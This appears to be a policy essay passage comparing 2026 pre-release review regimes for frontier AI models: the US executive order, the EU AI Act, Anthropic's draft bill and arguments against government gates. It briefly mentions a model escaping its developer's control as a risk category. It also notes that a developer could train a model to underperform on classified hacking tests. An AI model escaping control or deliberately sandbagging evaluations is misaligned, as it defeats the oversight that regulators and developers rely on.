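On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a framework in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The framework covers models whose hacking ability exceeds a threshold, as judged by the director of the National Security Agency using classified tests. Participation is voluntary, and the order may not be used to create a compulsory licence. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

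The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could take part and give the government only one week. The order also puts no limit on training or internal use.

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers, though it does not require approval before release either. Developers must notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and must assess and reduce those models' serious risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, testing a model itself, and telling the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would not remove private copies of published weights.

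A computing threshold is easier to check than perplexity, but it has a different weakness, because better algorithms let developers build a stronger model with the same number of operations. For this reason, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes considers perplexity a better basis for pacing.

| Rule or proposal | What it can delay | For how long | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US order of June 2026 | Release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days | The developer, which can decline to take part |
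| EU AI Act | Availability in the EU | Until the developer complies | European Commission |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Release or use | As long as the court orders | A federal judge |
| Amodei's speed limit | Use of a much more capable model to build its successors | 60 to 90 days, with extensions | An agency |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | Progress past a threshold | Until safeguards are sufficient | Not stated |

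Anthropic's draft bill, which it shared with members of Congress before Amodei's November essay, would set a very high bar for blocking a model. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. That department issued the order against Fable 5, so Anthropic has an obvious interest in involving a judge. Baker Botts adds that no incident the leading companies have disclosed has caused harm on this scale. The bill is meant to prevent such harm, but officials would need strong evidence of a danger nobody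 had yet seen.

In September the White House settled for a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines don't delay the release of any model. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that several bills in Congress would require testing before deployment or allow officials to suspend dangerous systems, but that none had become law by late November.

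### The case against government gates

In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at Washington's request. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* reports that the company accepted the delay as a short-term step but warned against making this level of government access and oversight permanent, arguing that the process could keep advanced tools from developers, businesses, security professionals and partners abroad. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

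His distinction is sensible. A government can test a model for dangerous abilities without choosing who may buy it, and officials who choose customers could favour their friends or punish their critics. But somebody has to decide which partners get a dangerous model first. If the government doesn't, the developer does, and it has commercial reasons to favour some partners over others.

A voluntary framework can also become compulsory in practice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls this one a "de facto" licensing system. The government had just forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 when it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion, regardless of the order's wording on licences.

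Secrecy makes this worse. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the government finished the framework in August but had not published it by September. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner wrote. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Large companies that have read the rules can prepare for them, while a small competitor may not know whether its model qualifies. The government has a good reason to keep its hacking tests classified, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but that doesn't justify hiding the procedure, the deadlines or the right to appeal.

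A more basic objection is that a gate delays only the developers who go through it. If a foreign company publishes the weights of a comparable model in the meantime, American defenders will have gained nothing by waiting. Lehane therefore wants compatible international standards as well as national ones, and Amodei wants coordination with China. With an open-weight lag of several months, a 30-day gate takes up a noticeable part of the defenders' head start, because the government gets access before the trusted partners do.

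How much that sets defenders back depends on what officials do with the month. If they only run tests, the partners start looking for flaws 30 days later than they could have. But the same executive order sets up a clearing house to find software flaws, check them and coordinate the distribution of patches. If the clearing house begins that work with the new model on the first day, the defenders' head start begins then too.
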